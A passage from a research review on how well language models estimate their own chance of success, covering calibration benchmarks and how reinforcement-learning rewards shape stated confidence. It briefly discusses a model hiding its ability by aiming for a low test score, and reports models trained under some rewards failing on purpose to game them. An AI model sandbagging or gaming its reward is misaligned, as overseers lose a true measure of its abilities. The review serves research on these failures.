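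Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, but poor because those probabilities were too high. The evidence for rationality is weaker than it may seem. One requirement is that utility should rise with wealth, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so a model with consistent cut-offs passes automatically. Consistency is a stricter requirement, but the researchers chose each cut-off afterwards to best fit the decisions, and a model that accepts nearly everything will fit a very low cut-off whatever its reasons. The model also wrote its probability just before its decision in the same reply, so the number may have influenced the decision without reflecting any prior confidence.

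Still, nothing in the results suggests that models attempt tasks after estimating a low chance of success. The estimates are therefore the more promising thing to fix, but lowering them would not be enough. A perfectly calibrated model in the example would estimate 67% for the first group and 36% for the second. With its cut-off still at 70%, it would decline everything and earn nothing, because the cautious cut-off had been offsetting inflated estimates. Even with the best cut-off, it would earn $15 out of a possible $50, and earning the rest would require better discrimination between tasks it would complete and tasks it would fail.

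Overconfidence can also make some kinds of deception harder. A model hiding its ability might aim for a particular low score on a test, which requires predicting which questions it can answer. If it overestimates how many it will get right, it will score below its target. Barkan and colleagues think the gap would be large and probably detectable for the models they tested.

### Confidence during long tasks

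The third experiment tested whether estimates improve once a model has started work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix reported problems in real software projects. One task failed for technical reasons. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It updated its estimated chance of success after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The instructions prioritized accurate estimates over success.

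All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. For the Sonnet models, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates solved tasks from failed ones, rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. The models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they went on to fail kept rising slowly until much of the separation was gone. Several Sonnet models recovered some of it when they reflected on the submitted work.

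OpenAI's models, except for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort, mostly got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures as they worked. But of the ten models and settings from both companies, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, also asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made in an ordinary review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when the prompt asked them to look for bugs. One plausible explanation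 is that agents accept their own work too readily when reviewing it, and that asking them to find faults partly corrects this.

An agent's confidence may also reflect the task's difficulty more than how the attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two by comparing attempts at different tasks with repeated attempts at the same one. It includes results for untrained Qwen2.5 agents, small models from 2024, in a text simulation of household chores. The 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 20% of attempts. Across different tasks, its step-by-step confidence distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Among attempts at the same task, where the difficulty is fixed, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Before the first step, it was 0.53, within the margin of error of chance.

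Failed attempts tend to run longer, so reaching a late step is itself a sign of likely failure. A rule that used only the number of steps taken had an AUROC of 0.75 within tasks, compared with 0.65 for the agent's stated confidence. When the researchers compared only steps at the same depth, the agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, so it carried some information beyond the step count. These agents are much weaker than those in the SWE-bench experiment, for which nobody has reported the same breakdown. But the SWE-bench AUROC also compares different tasks, so some of it may come from differences between those tasks.

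### Knowledge boundaries

Results on mathematics and science questions are similar, though the scoring complicates them. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including recognising the limits of their knowledge. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. The test of this ability used 453 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Each model answered the questions and, in separate conversations, said "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it could solve each one. Its score was the share of questions for which it said "Yes" and answered correctly, or said "No" and answered incorrectly.

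The scores are easy to misread. A model that always answers "Yes" scores exactly its accuracy, and one that always answers "No" scores 100% minus its accuracy, so on very hard questions the first scores badly and the second can score very well. Li and colleagues use a random baseline of 20.2%, but tossing a coin scores 50% on average whatever the model's accuracy, so beating their baseline is unimpressive.

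The category scores cover the abilities that could also be tested in people, which appears to leave only the knowledge-boundary task in the self-awareness category. Scores on the full set of questions run from 24% for Claude 3 Haiku to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, and 13 of the 18 models score below 50%. One would expect scores below 50% from models that usually say "Yes" to questions they then get wrong.

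Li and colleagues also tested 36 people in three groups: high-school students, doctoral students and engineers. Even the weakest group scored 50.6% above the median model in this category, though people answered only 15 of these questions. The comparison also favours people, because someone with no background in quantum chemistry will presumably fail a question about it and know that they will, whereas a model may have learned enough about the subject to produce a plausible wrong answer.

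### More recent models

Several 2026 studies cover newer models than those in the main experiments. Most of these studies measure confidence in an answer, so their results can't be compared with predictions made before an attempt.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy, calibration error and Brier scores for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The table below adds each model's skill, which is how much its Brier score improves on accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score of a base-rate predictor.

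| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | +0.079 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | +0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | +0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | +0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 | +0.024 |
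| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Gemini's score depends more on answering correctly, and Claude has about twice the skill at predicting its own failures. Claude Opus 4.6 also does better than Opus 4.5, which fits the trend of improvement that Barkan and colleagues saw among earlier Claude models. Not all recent models do well, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse than it would by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. A human tester had the lowest calibration error.

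Calibration was worse on a test of mathematical proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models filled gaps in proofs. It describes these three as respectable but no model as well calibrated. For a user who accepts only very confident answers, the error at the highest confidence level matters most. That error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, so on this test a user could rely on near-certainty from GPT-5.2 more than its average error suggests.

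*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the newest model in any of these studies, on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model chose 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and assigned each a probability. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. With only 87 problems, the margin of error is at least about ±0.1. The model had also left out the conjectures it rated as unlikely to be resolved, which may have been the easiest to tell apart from the rest. The result is still notable because the problems were unsolved, so the model could not simply recall whether a solution existed.

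### Why these comparisons cannot isolate reinforcement learning

Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models to do better on the long software tasks because they thought the training would encourage calibrated confidence and correction of mistakes. Instead, the reasoning models were comparable to the others or worse in both overconfidence and discrimination. Comparisons between released models cannot show that RL has no effect on self-assessment, or that it harms it.

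One reason is that the models differ in much more than RL. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o may differ in their training text, fine-tuning examples and the way their developers shaped their tone, any of which could affect the probabilities they state. The non-reasoning model isn't free of RL either, since developers commonly train such models with RL from human feedback.

Comparing a single model with reasoning on and off measures only the effect of reasoning before replying. It can't show what RL training did, because a model like GPT-5.1 has been through all of its RL in both cases. The effect of reasoning also varies. In AwarenessBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% on self-awareness with reasoning off and 56% with it on. For GPT-5 on *ConfidenceBench*, calibration error was 0.078 at the low setting, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high, but these differences are smaller than the variation between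 runs.

Differences in skill at the task also complicate comparisons between models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 57% on self-awareness in AwarenessBench, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, scored 37%. If both predicted success on nearly every question, R1 would score higher simply by answering more of them correctly. AUROC does not reward accuracy as directly, but accuracy still affects it, because a model that solves more problems has a different set of failures to predict. Isolating the effect of RL requires measuring the same model on the same problems before and after training, and accounting for any change in how many it solves.

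## What does reinforcement learning for correct answers do to self-assessment?

The usual reward in RLVR is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) argues that this encourages overconfident guessing.

### The incentive to guess

The usual RLVR reward does not penalize wrong answers. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns an average reward of p and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, each wrong solution cost a dollar, so a model did better on average by declining any contract with less than a 50% chance of success.

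Because of this difference, GRPO trains the model to guess rather than abstain. Suppose the model responds eight times to a hard question, with one correct guess, five wrong guesses and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while each wrong guess and each abstention gets −0.38. The average advantage across the six guesses is +0.13, so guessing becomes more likely and abstaining less likely.

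A model learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail, so the pressure to answer comes only from questions it sometimes gets right. But a habit of always answering could carry over to questions it can't get right.

The reward doesn't directly favour high stated confidence, because "It's Canberra, I'm certain" and "It's Canberra, but I'm only 50% sure" get the same reward. We can expect this incentive to make a model abstain less often, but we can't tell from it how the probabilities the model states will change.

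### More attempts at factual questions

The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the fall in abstentions "attempt inflation". It compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models on factual questions, and measures accuracy and calibration only on questions that all the models in a group attempted.

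| Model | Accuracy on shared questions | Expected calibration error | Questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 12.5% | 0.598 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT) | 10.5% | 0.692 | 102 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 10.0% | 0.684 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 17.5% | 0.640 | 76 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 | 63 |
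| DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | 27.5% | 0.496 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 34.6% | 0.317 | 81 |

The 14-billion-parameter RL model attempted 1,033 more questions than the instruction-tuned model but was slightly less accurate on the questions both models attempted. Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on the additional questions only as modest. If that accuracy were 10%, the RL model would have added about 100 correct answers and 930 wrong ones.

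RL may not have caused the drop in abstentions. The two R1-Distill models, which were trained by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, abstained about as rarely as the RL models. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with RL, so the distilled models may have learned this behavior from its outputs, but a model evidently doesn't need RL of its own to acquire it. The abstention count also includes any response from which the researchers could not extract an answer, so some of the drop may reflect better formatting.

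The calibration results are harder to interpret, partly because the paper describes the model's confidence in one place as stated by the model and in another as normally derived from token probabilities. The results are also mixed. Calibration error was higher for the RL models than for the instruction-tuned Qwen models, though only slightly at 32 billion parameters, but it was much lower for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3.

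### Does the best policy settle on one answer?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR. Take a single question and consider every response y the model could write. Let π(y) be the probability that it writes y, and let R(y) be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. The expected reward is

J = sum over all responses of π(y) × R(y)

which is the total probability the model gives to correct responses. J is a linear function of these probabilities, and a linear function on the set of all probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner of that set. Each corner is a distribution that puts probability 1 on a single response. A model can therefore earn the highest possible reward by always writing the same correct solution, word for word.

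In the main text, Ma and colleagues go further and claim that any optimal policy does this, unless training explicitly rewards varied output. The longer proof in the appendix supports only the weaker claim, because it shows that all distributions over correct responses are equally good. For example, a model that writes three correct solutions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected reward of 1, the same as a model that always writes the first. A penalty for drifting from a reference model would favour keeping the spread, but they trained without one.

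In practice, sampling may push a model towards one response even though the reward does not favor it. A solution that is already likely appears in more groups, so it is reinforced more often. Tu and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who found this tendency in GRPO.

When a model has settled on one response to a training question, its confidence on that question is justified, because it gives probability 1 to a correct response. It can be overconfident on other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that it will still give a response probability close to 1 when the question changes slightly, although the correct answer may have changed completely. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how often it happens.

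The proof concerns the probability that the model writes a particular text, regardless of its content, so it also doesn't cover verbal self-reports. A model could write "The answer is 12, and I am 60% confident" with probability 1 and still receive the full reward.

### How rising accuracy hides overconfidence

RLVR usually makes a model more accurate, which alone improves most self-assessment scores. For example, if a model always says it is 95% confident and training raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks from 45 percentage points to 5.

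| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overconfidence | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Skill against the base rate | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer becomes 40 percentage points less overconfident when training raises its success rate from 50% to 90%, but its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Even the skill score improves, because 95% is much closer to the new success rate.

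In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across datasets. They tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five sets of questions, and the models typically stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. Calibration error was therefore high on difficult questions and low on easy ones. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and close to −1 for the other three models. The study only tested reasoning models, so it can't show whether RL reduced or increased overconfidence.

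AUROC stays at 0.50 in the example, but it can also rise while the model's stated confidence stays the same. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on each of 50 school problems and 0.7 on each of 50 contest problems, both before and after training. Before training, it solves 25 school problems and 15 contest problems, for an AUROC of 0.60. After training, it solves all 50 school problems and 25 contest problems, for an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC rises because all the remaining failures are on contest problems, where the model's confidence was already lower.

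Researchers can limit these effects by testing the model on tasks where its accuracy hardly changed, or by looking only at questions it got wrong both before and after training. Mei and colleagues varied how long models reasoned before answering, and ran a similar check on questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence. Between the lowest and highest settings, average confidence rose by seven points for o3-mini and by two points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main results of the before-and-after studies of RLVR don't include this check.

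### The same model before and after training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes an early comparison of this kind, plotting calibration before and after the later stages of training. Mei and colleagues cite a calibration error of 0.7 (presumably 0.7%) for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, before RL from human feedback. They also cite the report as evidence that this training left the model's token probabilities poorly calibrated. The reward in that training was based on human preferences, so the result doesn't show how a reward for correct answers affects calibration.

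Ma and colleagues studied RLVR by using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off. They report that the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that its positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Higher accuracy tends to lower PCE, so a rise in PCE would be stronger evidence that training harmed calibration than a fall in calibration error would be that training improved it.

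In the paper's table of results, 0.312 and 0.362 are averages over five benchmarks, for confidence calculated from token probabilities. The text gives them as results on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a school mathematics contest, but the table's values for AIME24 alone are 0.431 and 0.505.

The average confidence doesn't fit the table either. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus expected calibration error, which for token probabilities on AIME24 after training is 0.425 + 0.370, or about 0.80. The confidence that rose above 0.98 must therefore come from a different measure or different problems. The same row gives a PCE of 0.505, which is higher than the expected calibration error. This is impossible if both use the same bins, because PCE adds up only some of the same terms. The direction of the change may well be right, but its size is uncertain.

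The model's stated confidence changed differently. It became less overconfident on average, with PCE falling from 0.426 to 0.363 across the five benchmarks as accuracy rose by 11 points. But it also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell on every benchmark, and the average dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, which is little better than chance. Token probabilities remained more informative, though their AUROC also fell, from 0.796 to 0.749.

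Two other studies measured stated confidence before and after RLVR. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with only pretraining, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, which left many questions unanswerable from the text provided. They asked the model for its confidence only during testing. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO three times on mathematics and three times on programming.

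The table compares the three studies. The last column is accuracy plus calibration error, which is the highest that the model's average stated confidence could have been. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals this sum.

| Test | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, training task | 0.397 → 0.630 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
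| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | 0.533 → 0.539 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 0.464 → 0.574 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.439 → 0.706 | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 0.455 → 0.581 | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.690 → 0.753 | 0.87 → 0.76 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming after training on mathematics | 0.455 → 0.495 | 0.418 → 0.315 | 0.690 → 0.721 | 0.87 → 0.81 |

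The first row shows the accuracy effect. Calibration error fell by 0.16 because the model answered more questions correctly. After training, its calibration error equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50, which is what a model would score if it said "100%" every time. On the six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This is the clearest evidence that RLVR can make stated confidence worse. However, the model's AUROC was only 0.54 before training, so its confidence was already a poor guide to which answers were correct.

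Fan and colleagues found instead that AUROC rose in both mathematics and programming. In single runs on mathematics, it also rose for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Average stated confidence on mathematics may have barely changed, in which case most of the fall in calibration error came from better answers. The rise in AUROC could also come partly from a change in which problems the model fails.

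In the last row, a model trained only on mathematics became four points more accurate at programming, but its calibration error there fell by ten points. The accuracy gain is too small to explain that drop, so the model must also have stated lower confidence or matched its confidence more closely to whether its answers were correct.

Ma and colleagues started from the same model as Fan and colleagues, used the same algorithm and trained on mathematics problems from the same collection, but the two studies' AUROC results went in opposite directions. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues asked for a number straight after the answer, while Fan and colleagues had the model first write an analysis of the steps that might be wrong. The maximum response length in training also differed, at about 3,000 tokens in the first study and 8,192 in the second. Chance may play a part too, because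 results varied between runs. One of the three mathematics runs by Fan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.82, while the average for all three was 0.775.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case that reasoning models are better at assessing themselves. It compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four underlying models, each with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on all three measures (calibration error, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons. However, two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical results in every column of the main tables. At least one set was presumably copied by mistake, which makes the count of 33 less reliable.

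Rising accuracy can't explain all of these gains. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 (57% vs. 64%), but it had a lower calibration error (0.209 vs. 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives and backtracks. To test this, they removed both behaviors from the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its calibration error on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. They also gave GLM-4 three examples of slow thinking in the prompt, without training it. Its calibration error on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

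These results show that a model can assess its answer better after writing out this kind of reasoning. They don't show that rewarding correct answers improves self-assessment, since the prompt alone was enough to produce the improvement in GLM-4, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned its reasoning by imitation. RL could help indirectly if it makes a model reason this way more often. Differences in whether models reasoned this way might also explain some of the disagreement between the before-and-after studies, because Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, while Fan and colleagues used a prompt that asked for something close to slow thinking.

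Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning raised calibration error on trivia from 0.042 to 0.109, but it also raised AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. If RL trained a model to hedge less, the model could become more overconfident without getting worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Which measures get worse?

Abstention falls most consistently. This is expected because rewarding correct answers encourages guessing, but training a model to imitate a reasoning model produces the same drop. Token probabilities appear to become more overconfident on mathematics. The calibration error of stated confidence usually falls on tasks like those used in training, but much of that fall comes from better answers. Where accuracy changed little, the error rose in one study and fell in another.

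Two studies found that AUROC for stated confidence declined, and one found that it improved. Rewarding only correct answers therefore does not always lower it.

All three before-and-after studies measured confidence after the model had answered, so they don't show whether RLVR changes a model's ability to predict success before it starts or to choose which problems to hand over. They also didn't test whether RLVR changes how well a model can name the kinds of error it makes. The models in the results above had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the effect on the largest models is unknown.

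## Can a model be rewarded for stating its confidence accurately?

Reinforcement learning can make a model's stated confidence more accurate if the reward depends on that confidence as well as on the answer. On tasks like those used in training, this usually improves calibration a great deal and lowers accuracy by at most a few points. Models also get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the size of this improvement varies more. On unfamiliar tasks, much of the gain in calibration disappears. All of this work trains the confidence a model states after answering, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn to decide beforehand which problems to delegate.

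### The RLCR reward

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. A reward based on the Brier score is minus the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. Under this reward, a wrong answer with confidence 0 gets the same reward as a correct answer with confidence 1, and it is much easier to be sure of being wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

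Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

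A model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. Any other report reduces the expected reward by (q − p)², so overstating or understating the probability by 0.2 reduces it by 0.04. When q = p, the expected reward is p², so the model also gets a higher expected reward for giving answers that are more likely to be correct.

Over a whole test, the average RLCR reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. The three rules in the earlier example all solve 60 of 100 problems, so RLVR would give each an average of 0.60. RLCR would give 0.27 to Rule A, which always says 0.9, and 0.36 to Rule B, which always says 0.6. Rule C, which separates easier problems from harder ones, would get 0.45. RLCR therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration. However, a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does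 best by stating its overall accuracy every time.

RLCR can also train a model on questions it never solves, which provide no learning signal under RLVR. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, and four state a confidence of 0.9 and four state 0.3, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.09, with an average of −0.45. Damani and colleagues subtract the group average but do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.36 for the high-confidence answers and +0.36 for the low-confidence ones. Training therefore makes low confidence more likely on questions of this kind.

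### Why not use the logarithmic score?

The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the same one-point bonus for being correct, an honest model can expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under either reward. The table compares this with an honest attempt.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt, squared score (RLCR) | Honest attempt, logarithmic score |
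|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic score, a model with less than about a 65% chance of success does better by failing on purpose. When the stated confidence q is low, a correct answer is penalized more than a wrong one, and the bonus for being correct must be at least as large as this difference to remove the incentive to fail. With the squared score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the one-point bonus. With the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

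Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the squared score, it made real predictions and got 34% right. But on HotpotQA, the multi-paragraph questions from their RLVR experiment, the model reached 59.5% accuracy with the logarithmic score, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%.

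Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find deliberate failure on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random. Its accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
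| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| RLCR with the squared penalty doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Doubling the penalty changes the honest model's expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. As expected, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under both of these rewards, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems, DeepMath-103K, but by a few points at most on another, BigMath. The reason for this difference is not yet clear. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to about a fifth prevented the problem.

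### Rewards that favour over- or underconfidence

Many rewards make honesty and correct answers optimal, but they penalise mistakes about confidence differently. Tan and colleagues describe these rewards in terms of exams, each with a threshold t, that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above t. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is like agreeing to answer in every exam with a threshold below 0.7. Apart from a constant bonus, every reward that never favours dishonesty or deliberate failure is a weighted sum of such exams. RLCR gives the exam with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so exams with high thresholds count for less.

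Weighting every threshold equally produces what Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, which gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Exams with high thresholds have the harshest penalties for wrong answers, so the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Other weightings do the opposite. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the expected losses are as follows.

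| Reward | Loss from stating 0.7 | Loss from stating 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A reward that tolerates overconfidence (Overconfidence-4) | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

An ideal learner would state 0.5 under all three, so the differences matter only because real training is not optimal. In experiments with three small models, confidence relative to accuracy generally followed the predicted order, and training on correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where frequent formatting errors distorted the results.

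Even a reward with the right optimum can lower accuracy in practice. On the easy DeepMath problems, the Qwen2.5 model got 53% right after correctness-only training but 33% after training with the hybrid reward, although it could not earn more hybrid reward by failing on purpose.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence score.

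The researchers compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence estimate from an RLVR model. One used a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict which of the model's solutions were correct. Another used the average probability of the tokens in the answer. They also trained an RLVR model further with a calibration reward that affected only its analysis and confidence. "Other tasks" in the table means six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

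| Training data and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR, then confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
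| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the written uncertainty analysis. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

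Discrimination improved less. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 under RLVR to 0.21 under RLCR. A predictor that always stated the base rate of 62% would have scored about 0.24, so a model could get most of the improvement just by no longer claiming near-certainty. The model trained further on its confidence alone scored much like Rule B, with a calibration error of only 0.08 but an AUROC of 0.53.

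On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR's stated confidence did, as measured by AUROC, so RLCR may work partly by teaching a model to report information it already has. In mathematics, the separate classifier, which was given only the problem and the written solution, distinguished correct from incorrect solutions better than the RLCR model did when judging its own work.

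Fine-tuning the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, and then training it with RLCR, raised its AUROC in mathematics to 0.78. But its accuracy on other tasks fell to 44%, compared with 51% for RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the instructions telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 50%.

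### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a conflict. Their proof considers the possible responses to a single question and makes two main assumptions:

- The model is overconfident, so its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.
- Its more confident responses are more likely to be correct.

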